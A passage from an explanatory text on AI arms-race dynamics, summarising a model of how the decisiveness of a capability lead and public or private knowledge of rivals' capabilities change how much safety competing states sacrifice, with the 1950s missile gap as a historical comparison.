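where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 55 per cent when *m* is 2, 65 per cent when *m* is 6, and 98 per cent when *m* is 40. A higher *m* gives both states more reason to neglect safety.

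If the states know each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less intensely, or that they are close and take greater risks to win. In the numerical example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

The extreme case, in which even the smallest lead guarantees victory, shows why. Suppose the loser forfeits 90 per cent of the value of winning, even if there is no disaster. If the leader is ahead by 0.45 in capability, it chooses a safety level that leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If it is ahead by only 0.09, the chance is 90 per cent. If it is ahead by 0.90 or more, it chooses complete safety.

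Disaster is at least as likely when each state knows only its own capability as when neither knows its own or its rival's. A state that does not know whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to take risks. Better capability tests could therefore make an AI race more dangerous even if nobody published the results, although they would also help developers recognise systems that needed more safety work.

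Secrecy carries its own risks, as the missile race of the 1950s shows. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages" but offered no proof. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. By the time it learned in 1961 that it had overestimated the Soviet force, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.
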